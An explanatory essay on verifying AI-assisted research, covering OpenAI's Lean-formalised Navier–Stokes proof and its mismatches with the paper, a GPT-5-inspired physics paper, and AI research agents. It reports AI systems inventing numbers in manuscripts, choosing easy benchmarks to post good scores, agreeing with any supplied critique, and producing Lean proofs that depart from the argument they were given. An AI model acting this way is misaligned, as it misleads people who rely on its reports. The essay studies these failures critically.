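### Which Navier–Stokes problem the theorem addresses

OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that a smooth fluid flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The written proof is 166 pages long, and the Lean code is 616,000 lines long, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

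The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem.

| Alternative | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What a solver has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Every suitable smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | A repeating pattern in space | None | The same |
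| C | Infinite space | A smooth force is allowed | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time |
| D | A repeating pattern in space | A smooth force is allowed | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for all time |

OpenAI presents its two formal theorems as alternatives C and D. According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's Lean code repository, the theorems apply to every positive value of viscosity, the fluid's resistance to flowing. A proof for one viscosity would have been enough, since changing the units of time turns a breakdown at one viscosity into a breakdown at any other.

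*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force. Alternative C doesn't settle that version, because the flow might break down only when a force acts on it. A breakdown without any force would be a stronger result, because it would disprove A and also prove C, which allows the force to be zero. A correct proof of C is still a solution under the official wording, but a report that a fluid left to itself can reach infinite speed would misstate what OpenAI claimed.

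The force also shows how a small slip could make the formal statement almost worthless. Rearranged, the main equation is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu,

where f is the force, u the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. An author could choose any incompressible flow whose speed grows without limit and use this formula to define the force. Normally the force would then grow without limit too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth, and OpenAI describes its solution in these terms.

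A formal version of C that required the force to be smooth only until the moment of breakdown would leave out the hard part. C would also be easy to prove if the formal version didn't require the starting flow to be incompressible. The equations apply to incompressible fluids, so a starting flow that violates this condition has no solution, and C would follow immediately. Because C states that no solution exists, any unnecessary condition in the definition of a solution also makes C easier to prove. A file with any of these errors could still compile and pass an axiom audit.

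In January 2026, a Lean user argued that the formal statement behind an earlier claimed Navier–Stokes solution was wrong. In the same discussion, Tomas Skrivan remembered the repository that supplied the statement as mostly AI-generated, with "lots of issues" (Lean community, 2026).

OpenAI provides instructions for checking its theorems with Comparator, but these are part of OpenAI's own repository, so a user still has to compare the challenge file with Fefferman's description. A separately written formal statement would help. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states all four alternatives in Lean and predates OpenAI's proof. If somebody proved in Lean that OpenAI's theorem implies DeepMind's version of alternative C, a serious mistake would have to be present in both statements, which is unlikely if the two groups worked independently.

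### How a wrong proof turns into a right one

Suppose the formal statement is correct. The kernel has then established that the theorem is true, and many readers will assume that it has also checked the proof in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of why it may not have. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

Their deliberately wrong proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1, but the product equals −1. The assertion is also wrong because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0.

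When asked to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof that compiles, GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that Lean had verified the original argument.

In another example, the written proof was already correct. The theorem is about a symmetric matrix A, a square grid of numbers that stays the same when reflected in its main diagonal. It states that the trace of A², the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that every number off the diagonal of A becomes 0, which makes the trace of A² a sum of squares. The model's Lean proof skips this step, because the symmetry of A already makes the trace a sum of squares. For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, the trace of A² is a² + 2b² + c². The Lean proof is arguably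 better, but it doesn't check the argument the user supplied.

Both outcomes follow from the way such systems work. The AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof with the written proof as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the draft proves the formal statement, but not that it follows the written proof. If the written proof has a fatal error, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can finish only by departing from the written proof.

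Lean's acceptance may therefore be weak evidence for the written proof, and it becomes weaker as AI systems get better at proving theorems for themselves. Suppose an AI system finds an accepted Lean proof for 95 per cent of correct written proofs, and also for 60 per cent of flawed proofs of true theorems, by repairing or replacing them. If half of the written proofs are flawed, 61 per cent of those with an accepted Lean proof are correct. If the system improves until it succeeds 95 per cent of the time in both cases, that share falls to 50 per cent, and an accepted Lean proof no longer gives any information about whether the written proof is correct.

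The lab could recover some of this information by changing what the system has to produce. It could write every numbered lemma of the paper in Lean beforehand and require the system to prove each one exactly as stated. A false lemma would then stop the system, though it still wouldn't have to follow the paper's reasoning between lemmas. Somebody would also have to check that each formal lemma matched the paper, which is a lot of work for 166 pages.

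### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and described two differences. The simpler one is in the estimate in Lemma 8.6. In this lemma, φ solves the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function that repeats in two directions and N is the derivative (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker.

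The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. A repeating function is a sum of waves, each labelled by a frequency k. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies the wave by about |k|^m, and solving the equation can multiply it by another |k|, so the result is at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies with |k| close to r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. The paper uses this argument, while the Lean proof relies on a general lemma for waves that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative of F.

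The paper's estimate thus holds up when checked by hand, assuming the bound it uses for solving the equation is right. The weaker Lean estimate is enough for the Lean proof because F has infinitely many derivatives, so needing one more is not a problem. The mismatch gives no reason to doubt either proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean code for it.

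The other mismatch involves a different argument as well as a different bound. It occurs in Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions of the same problem must coincide. Let w be the difference between their velocities. Both proofs have to bound an integral that involves the difference between the pressures, taken over part of a large region of size R. The two bounds are:

| Version | Upper bound on the integral |
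|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)] |

Here B measures the size of w in the region, A measures how steeply w changes there, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R and may differ between the two bounds. The final terms agree once the paper's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but A appears only in the Lean version. The paper also bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean bound would need a bound on A in terms of B.

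The quantity A enters because the two proofs differ in how they control Riesz transforms, operations that help express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The paper cites a known theorem that controls them when size is measured by averaging the 3/2 power of a function. The Lean proof uses only the version for squares, which is much easier to prove from scratch, and makes up the difference with an inequality involving a derivative of w, which produces A. The AI system probably chose this route to avoid formalising the cited theorem. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment before the final time, while the paper's bound holds at almost every moment.

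GPT-6 Astra also identified both mismatches, each in a little over three minutes, after Bastounis and colleagues directed it to the relevant parts of the paper. AI tools may therefore make this kind of comparison much faster. The manual checking, however, was "delicate and highly time consuming". Two examples also don't show how common such differences are in the rest of the proof.

### What the mismatches imply

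Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean formalisation does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. This follows from their examples, and also from the design of the loop alone. They explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes that the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, while OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

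OpenAI's explanation fits the pressure bound well. It would also mean that the company has one proof that Lean has checked and another that referees still need to check. If the written proof has an error, the theorem will still hold, but mathematicians could waste months trying to learn the method from the paper.

"Mistranslation" is a harsh word for some of these differences. OpenAI describes its repository as a formalisation of the "results presented in" its papers, and a different proof of the same result is consistent with that description. The difference in the Lemma 8.6 estimate is harder to reconcile with it, since a lemma is also a result. It would be fair to describe the release as a proof of the main theorem that Lean has accepted, with the caveat that nobody should assume Lean has checked any particular lemma in the paper without comparing that lemma with the formal version.

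### Why no program can resolve every ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also claim, much more broadly, that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their argument starts with a textbook that defines a number n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is school algebra, but it has meaning only if n exists. For the equation x₁ + x₂ = n, no such n exists, because every natural number n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0.

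A careless translation still compiles, because Mathlib's command for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra. A faithful translator would have to notice that nothing satisfies the original definition and decline to translate it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide correctly for every equation of this type whether n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. More complicated definitions lead to even harder problems.

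This theorem concerns all possible texts, so it leaves open whether someone can resolve the ambiguities in a particular paper. Similarly, despite Turing's theorem, anyone can tell that a program that prints one word and exits will halt. In the example above, one line of reasoning was enough. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the evidence about OpenAI's paper, where the mismatches were found by comparing lines of text and code.

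The theorem also doesn't show that an AI translator must make mistakes. A cautious translator could require a proof that n exists before using it, and decline whenever it found none. It would turn down some good texts, but it would not mistranslate this type of definition. The theorem rules out a translator that is always faithful and never declines a text it could have translated. Bastounis and colleagues call current systems "doomed to mistranslate" because they guess until Lean accepts. That criticism is fair for systems that never decline, but the fault lies in how they use the result of Lean's check.

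### What independent checks have found

By 20 September, Gamburd had found no public announcement that outsiders had built the Navier–Stokes code, audited its axioms, or confirmed that the formal theorems are Clay's C and D. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, from the same month, also described the independent review as incomplete and included comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim in that review. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the paper very hard to read.

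Hansen's opinion in the autumn is more useful than general confidence in Lean, because his group had worked through parts of the code and had reason to look for faults. But it is still only an opinion about the statement, and the group's published comparison covers lemmas deep inside the proof rather than the statement itself. Hindustan Times reported that the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard, at the Royal Society in October, criticised AI labs for doing only part of the job.

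The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's own evaluation as deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled. It adds that the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

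Checkers moved much faster on the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of it that he had developed with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof the next day, although the code is 17 million lines long. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis.

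The length of the proof mattered little for this comparison. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines, uses a standard definition of the zeta function, and was public long before Alpöge's proof. Alternative C needs definitions of a smooth solution, a permitted force and bounded energy, and a checker has to compare each with the official description. A library of agreed formal statements for important open problems would make this work easier and remove the suspicion that a solver had chosen a convenient version.

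On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, the version of the problem that OpenAI's theorem leaves open. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported soon afterwards that nobody outside the team had checked this claim. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that, according to the paper's repository, a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not yet been released.

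## Whether a correct calculation answers the question asked

Physicists rarely state their claims in Lean, so readers usually have to work out from the equations what a calculation establishes and whether that matches the claim in the abstract. Even specialists can get this wrong. A well-documented example is a 2025 paper in Physics Letters B by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University.

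In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu writes that he thinks it is the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI system. He had been testing several models on a paper he co-wrote in 2014. GPT-5 summarised it accurately and later suggested a new approach to the same problem. Hsu then had some model instances produce the steps of the calculation and others check them. A journal accepted the article after peer review, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicised it.

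### Quantum mechanics with a nonlinear term

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes over time. The standard theory is linear, which means the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. If a particle is in a superposition of two states, each part evolves as if the other were not there.

In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed testable nonlinear alternatives to standard quantum mechanics. A simple one adds the term λ⟨O⟩O to the Hamiltonian. Here O is a measurable quantity, λ sets the strength of the effect, and ⟨O⟩ is the expectation value of O, the average result of measuring it on many copies of the current state. Because ⟨O⟩ depends on the state, the Hamiltonian does too.

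Hsu asked whether such theories can be compatible with relativity. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Spacetime can therefore be sliced into successive moments in many ways, and a theory's predictions should not depend on the choice of slicing. Physicists call this property foliation independence.

The approach GPT-5 suggested goes back to Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, who described how a quantum state changes when a slice moves forward at just one point. When two points, x and y, are too far apart for light to travel between them in the time available, moving the slice forward at x and then at y produces the same final slice as the opposite order, so the final state should be the same too. In the linear theory, this holds if H(x) and H(y), the parts of the Hamiltonian that act at x and y, commute,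 meaning that H(x)H(y) = H(y)H(x). Microcausality is the assumption that all measurable quantities at such points commute.

A nonlinear theory adds a term N_x that depends on the state. Moving the slice at y changes the state, which may in turn change N_x, so the condition needs extra terms:

[H(x) + N_x, H(y) + N_y] + iħ(δ_y N_x − δ_x N_y) = 0.

Here [A, B] means AB − BA, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and δ_y N_x is the change in N_x when the slice moves at y. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) presents this as a way to determine when nonlinear terms violate relativity, and concludes that they generally do.

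### Six control cases

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued that the condition detects something else. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) considers three linear Hamiltonians and three nonlinear ones, which Hsu's paper had already tested. Each nonlinear Hamiltonian replaces one operator with its expectation value or, in the local case, multiplies the operator by that value. In the table, O and P are quantities defined at a single point, and G is a factor that is zero unless y is in the past of x and close enough for an influence from y to have reached x.

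| Type of Hamiltonian | Linear version | Satisfies the condition? | Nonlinear version | Satisfies the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | O(x) | Yes | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x) | Yes, if microcausality holds |
| Nonlocal | O(y)P(x) | No | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x) | No |
| Nonlocal, with a delay | G(x, y)O(y)P(x) | No | G(x, y)⟨O(y)⟩P(x) | No |

The linear and nonlinear versions give the same result in every row, but making a local Hamiltonian nonlocal changes the result. The condition therefore distinguishes local Hamiltonians from nonlocal ones.

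The linear examples are controls. Two of them fail the condition, and nonlinearity can't be the reason. The most damaging case for Hsu's paper is the local nonlinear Hamiltonian, which is Weinberg's proposal. It satisfies the condition, even though Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that it conflicts with relativity.

Hsu knew that Weinberg's form satisfies the condition if microcausality holds. He argued that nonlinear evolution eventually destroys microcausality, because the evolution depends on the state and is "not unitary in the usual sense". The paper's conclusion about Weinberg's theory depends on this additional argument. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri points out that the argument shows only that microcausality might fail, and suspects that it does not fail for local terms.

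### A signal between two entangled particles

Gisin and Polchinski's objection involves entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share two particles in the singlet state, so if both measure spin along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Let Z be the vertical spin of Bob's particle, +1 for up and −1 for down, and let the particle's Hamiltonian be λ⟨Z⟩Z.

Before anyone measures, Bob's particle is equally likely to be up or down, so ⟨Z⟩ is 0, his Hamiltonian is 0, and nothing happens to his particle. If Alice measures the vertical spin of her particle and finds it up, Bob's particle is now down and ⟨Z⟩ is −1. Her measurement has instantly changed his Hamiltonian to −λZ from a distance. As Oppenheim notes, her measurement operator still commutes with Z, so checking whether the operators commute does not reveal the problem.

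Alice can use this effect to send a message if she measures along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical. Bob's particle then points one way or the other along that axis, with equal probability. In one case ⟨Z⟩ is about 0.71, and the Hamiltonian makes the spin rotate around the vertical axis. In the other case ⟨Z⟩ is about −0.71, and the spin rotates at the same speed in the opposite direction. The horizontal parts of the two spins start out opposite, so after a quarter turn each they point the same way. If Bob measures spin in that direction, he gets +1 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if Alice had done nothing. With enough pairs of particles, Bob can tell whether Alice made her measurement, even before a light signal from her could reach him.

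This can't happen in the linear theory, because Bob's Hamiltonian is the same in both cases. The two possible spins rotate in the same direction and stay opposite, so his results still average to zero.

The Tomonaga–Schwinger condition doesn't detect this because it only compares two orders of smooth evolution and doesn't include a measurement like Alice's, which abruptly changes the state of both particles.

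### Which kind of conflict with relativity

In February 2026, the physicist Lajos Diósi published a more technical criticism. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* argues that Weinberg's local form satisfies the condition without qualification. In the standard way of setting up such a calculation, the fields evolve under the ordinary linear Hamiltonian and only the state evolves nonlinearly, so the fields continue to commute. Moving the slice at y changes ⟨O(x)⟩ by an amount proportional to the average of [H(y), O(x)], which is zero, so the extra terms vanish.

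Hsu had supported his argument about microcausality with *Locality and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014), in which he and Ho found that a nonlinear term can entangle distant systems almost instantly. According to Diósi, the term in that paper was already nonlocal. If the term is local and the two particles start unentangled, each particle's Hamiltonian depends only on its own average, so the particles evolve separately and never become entangled.

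Diósi agrees with Oppenheim that faster-than-light signalling requires entanglement and a measurement that changes the shared state. But Oppenheim says the local theory violates Lorentz invariance, the symmetry relativity is based on, while Diósi says the equation respects relativity and only causality fails. They disagree partly about what the question was. Hsu's calculation doesn't support his conclusion about Weinberg's theory under either reading of the question. If he was asking whether the evolution is the same in every slicing, his condition gives the right answer for that theory, and his conclusion is wrong. If he was asking whether the theory remains compatible with relativity once people make measurements, his conclusion is right, but the condition doesn't establish it.

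Hsu could have seen the problem from older examples. Kibble (1978), in *Relativistic Models of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, built models from simple relativistic field theories in which the parameters depend on local expectation values, but Hsu's paper doesn't cite them. Diósi's own example is semiclassical gravity, in which gravity responds to the average behaviour of quantum matter. This theory also has a nonlinear Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which could not be covariant if Hsu's conclusion were correct.

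### What the condition may still rule out

The condition may still be useful for a theory that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed in 2021. They designed the theory so that no influence travels faster than light. In the form Hsu tested, the Hamiltonian at x depends on averages at earlier points from which light could have reached x. This form is the nonlinear case in the last row of the table, and it fails the condition.

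Kajuri thinks this may be the paper's most important result. He distinguishes two ways for a term to be nonlocal. In O(y)P(x), the operators act at two points, and the ordinary commutators are enough to detect this. In ⟨O(y)⟩P(x), the operator acts only at x, but the number multiplying it depends on what happens at y. The commutators then vanish, and only the extra terms in Hsu's condition detect the nonlocality.

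Hsu made a similar point in a comment on Oppenheim's blog, suggesting that the conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He added that researchers still propose nonlinear theories, which are notoriously hard to prove impossible. Oppenheim replies in his paper that Gisin and Polchinski's objection already applies to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, because the evolution of each particle still depends on the shared state. But Kajuri notes that Kaplan and Rajendran also abandon the idea that measurement collapses the state, which the argument about Alice and Bob relies on. If their theory avoids the objection that way, a different test would be valuable.

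However, Hsu's calculation for this theory needs closer checking. It assumes that moving the slice at y changes averages at points in the shared past of x and y. In a causal theory, those averages should already be fixed. If they are, the extra terms vanish and the theory satisfies the condition after all. Kajuri, who defends the result, says he had not read Kaplan and Rajendran's paper.

Kajuri also raised a more basic worry, that Hsu's starting equation might not be well defined. In a paper Kajuri dates to 1994, Torre and Varadarajan showed that when spacetime has more than two dimensions, the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach has a problem even for the simplest quantum field. The evolution from one arbitrary slice to another generally does not correspond to a unitary operator, which standard quantum mechanics requires. Kajuri concluded that if the equation is not well defined, all the results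 in Hsu's paper could be invalid.

Hsu answered that the problem arises only when many small movements of the slice add up to a large one. Each small movement is still well defined, and his condition concerns only those. This is a reasonable defence of using the condition to reject theories, since a theory that fails for small movements has a problem regardless of what happens with large ones. But it does not show that a theory satisfying the condition works as a whole. Kajuri thought a more abstract version of the approach might survive, but was not sure.

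### What the reviewers missed

Like the journal's referees, Oppenheim missed the problem at first. In his first response, a blog post called *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he complained that the paper answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier, and said he had no reason to believe it was wrong. After a closer look, he realised that the condition tested a different property, and he updated the post on 7 December.

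Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also failed to identify the error when he asked them to review the paper, and recognised it only after explicit prompting. According to his blog post, Gemini called the paper a breakthrough until he pointed out the earlier work. GPT-5.1 fairly questioned the paper's novelty, noting that it made no new contribution, but missed the problem with the support for the paper's claim.

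This was an informal trial on one paper, using models that are now about a year old, so it gives no general error rate for AI judges. It does show why a model's agreement with a criticism is weak evidence that the criticism is right. In the same post, Oppenheim describes giving a model another physics paper and telling it that the paper had at least two significant mistakes. The model couldn't find them, but when he supplied his own critique, it immediately agreed that the paper was fatally flawed.

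People make this kind of mistake too. Peter Woit called Hsu's paper nonsense on his blog. In the comments on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said this was somewhat harsh. She wrote that hundreds of peer-reviewed papers on the foundations of physics confuse different concepts, including nonlocality and nonlinearity, in the same way.

### Comparing the proved claim with the intended one

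A reader can catch many such mistakes by writing down what the calculation proves next to what the authors want to conclude. Hsu's calculation proves, at most, that a theory of the type he considers must satisfy the condition for its evolution to be the same in every slicing. He wants to conclude that nonlinear theories generally conflict with relativity. The calculation can rule out a theory that fails the condition, but it doesn't settle whether a theory that satisfies it is compatible with relativity. Weinberg's theory satisfies the condition, so some other argument has to show that it conflicts with relativity.

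The reader can then try cases whose answers are already known. Suppose a proposed test for prime numbers only checks whether a number is odd. The test gives the right answer for every number from 3 to 8. It fails at 9, which is odd but not prime. Trying a hundred more even numbers would not have revealed the error, because the test correctly rejects them all. The useful cases have either the intended property or its likely substitute, but not both, such as a Hamiltonian that is nonlinear but local.

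A false claim can pass every test case the reader thinks of, and experts may disagree about the right answer for a case, as Diósi and Oppenheim do about Weinberg's theory. On an open problem, there may be no known case that separates the intended claim from the proved one. The reader can then imagine a case where the proved claim is true and the intended claim is false. This approach works well for two results in OpenAI's October 2026 release.

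### A zero-free region and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI titled one of its manuscripts "The Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis". Qubit's *„A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) reported that the release solved none of the five remaining Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* mentioned "advances related to" three of them, including the Riemann hypothesis. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the second could easily think the release had solved one of these problems.

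The manuscript rules out zeros of the zeta function only where the real part exceeds 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6 would disprove the hypothesis but would not contradict OpenAI's theorem. Because the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about 1/2, the theorem confines their real parts to the range from 1/8 to 7/8. Mathematicians already knew that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem narrows the strip that can contain the zeros by a quarter.

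Removing that quarter would still be a major advance. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, explains in a post quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) that the earlier zero-free regions became thinner higher up the strip. A fixed boundary also gives a much better estimate of the number of primes below a number x. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the error is at most about x^(7/8) with OpenAI's theorem and x^(1/2) with the Riemann hypothesis. When x is 10²⁴, these bounds are 10²¹ and 10¹².

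Work on the de Bruijn–Newman constant, which is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, shows the same difference. Mathematicians had already proved that the constant is at most 0.2. Hakimoglu-Brown (2026), in *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant*, calculates that the 7/8 boundary and a classical theorem give a bound of only 0.28125, which is weaker than the known one. Combining the boundary with published numerical work improves the bound to 0.13963. Hakimoglu-Brown had not checked OpenAI's proof, so the theorem states the 7/8 boundary as an explicit assumption. If the theorem's own proof is sound, it remains correct as a conditional statement even if OpenAI's proof is wrong.

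Follow-up papers have not brought the 7/8 boundary much closer to 1/2. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), assuming several of OpenAI's results, moves it from 0.875 to 0.8748867, about 0.03 per cent of the distance to 1/2. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) reaches only 599/600. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version of that proof from the author's idea. If the proof is correct, it supports the claim that a fixed zero-free strip exists, but not that the strip extends to 7/8.

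In another respect, OpenAI's theorem is broader than the Riemann hypothesis. Hakimoglu-Brown notes that it also covers every Dirichlet L-function and a family of Hecke L-functions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make only the zeta part of the theorem redundant.

### One family of shapes and the Hodge conjecture

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex numbers. Adding more equations picks out smaller shapes inside a given one, and each of these determines a *class*, an algebraic object that records how it sits inside the larger shape. Every class that arises this way has certain properties, and mathematicians call any class with those properties a Hodge class, whether or not it comes from a smaller shape. The conjecture states that every Hodge class on a smooth shape of this kind (a projective variety) is a combination, with fractions as coefficients,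 of classes that do come from smaller shapes.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, describes OpenAI's result as a proof for complex abelian varieties with complex multiplication (CM). An abelian variety is a projective variety whose points can be added together somewhat like numbers. The simplest examples are elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − x. This curve has CM because it has an extra symmetry. Replacing x with −x and y with iy, where i is the square root of −1, multiplies both sides of the equation by −1, which leaves the curve unchanged. Most elliptic curves have no such symmetry.

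An imagined counterexample can show how OpenAI's theorem differs from the full Hodge conjecture. If somebody found a Hodge class that violated the conjecture on an abelian variety without CM, or on a variety that is not abelian, the full conjecture would be false, but OpenAI's theorem could still be true. Checking known cases such as elliptic curves is little help, because the conjecture is easy to prove for them with or without CM.

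The theorem would nevertheless have consequences beyond CM abelian varieties. *What the Machine Invented* explains that the theorem, combined with earlier results by the mathematician James Milne, implies the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields, a related statement about shapes defined over number systems with finitely many elements. Milne's results do not extend OpenAI's result to the general Hodge conjecture.

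## Whether data and experiments support the conclusion

A reader can compare OpenAI's theorem about CM abelian varieties with the Hodge conjecture because both statements are written down. An experimental claim also depends on facts outside the paper, such as whether anyone ran the experiment and whether the samples were clean.

A kernel can check a formal proof because the file contains the whole argument, but no program can check an experiment this way. A program can confirm that ten measurements average 0.87, but the numbers look the same whether an instrument recorded them or somebody made them up. Even genuine data don't imply a conclusion the way axioms imply a theorem. A drug may help all 50 patients in a trial and fail to help the next 50. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), an account of AI agents that ran three studies of human cognition, notes that there is no objective test of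 a scientific manuscript's quality and relies on expert review instead.

Software can still catch some inconsistencies in reported results, though invented results can also be consistent. If ten people each give a whole-number rating, their average has to be a multiple of 0.1, so a reported average of 3.48 is impossible. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites statcheck, a program that recomputed statistics in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of them.

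### Five places where a study can fail

Suppose an AI agent tests a tutoring program and reports that the program helps children understand fractions. The argument consists of a question, a measurement, an analysis, a result and a stated conclusion, and it can fail at any stage.

| Stage | Typical failure | In the tutoring study |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The measure misses the concept | The agent counts the exercises children finish, not what they understand |
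| Use of the data | Test data leak into training | The children have already practised the questions in the final test |
| Analysis | The agent chooses the analysis after seeing the results | It compares children by age, sex and school until one group shows an improvement |
| Result | The agent invents data or reports an experiment it didn't run | It fills in marks for a class that never sat the test |
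| Conclusion | The claim is wider than the sample | Sixty children at one school improve, and the paper recommends the program for every child |

An AI agent's arithmetic can be correct even when its conclusion is unsupported. A reader who knows the subject can often spot a poor measure or an overbroad conclusion from the paper alone. Leaked data, discarded analyses and invented results are much harder to detect because the paper may not disclose them.

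### Sakana's AI Scientist and its successors

In 2024 Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested it on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that did run was supposed to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy while using more computing resources. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers.

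That test used GPT-4o and is now mainly of historical interest, because later systems have written more convincing papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The paper also explains why this is weak evidence. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers also don't normally see what happened during the experiments.

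### Easy benchmarks and leaked test data

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined what such systems do before they write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, they gave AI Scientist v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, an artificial task that neither could have seen in training. Each system had to develop a model that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

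Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets across five difficulty levels and asked it to choose four. AI Scientist v2 made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest level when the list included the best previous score for each dataset, and 18 per cent when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. A good score on easy datasets may be real, but it doesn't measure how well a method works in general.

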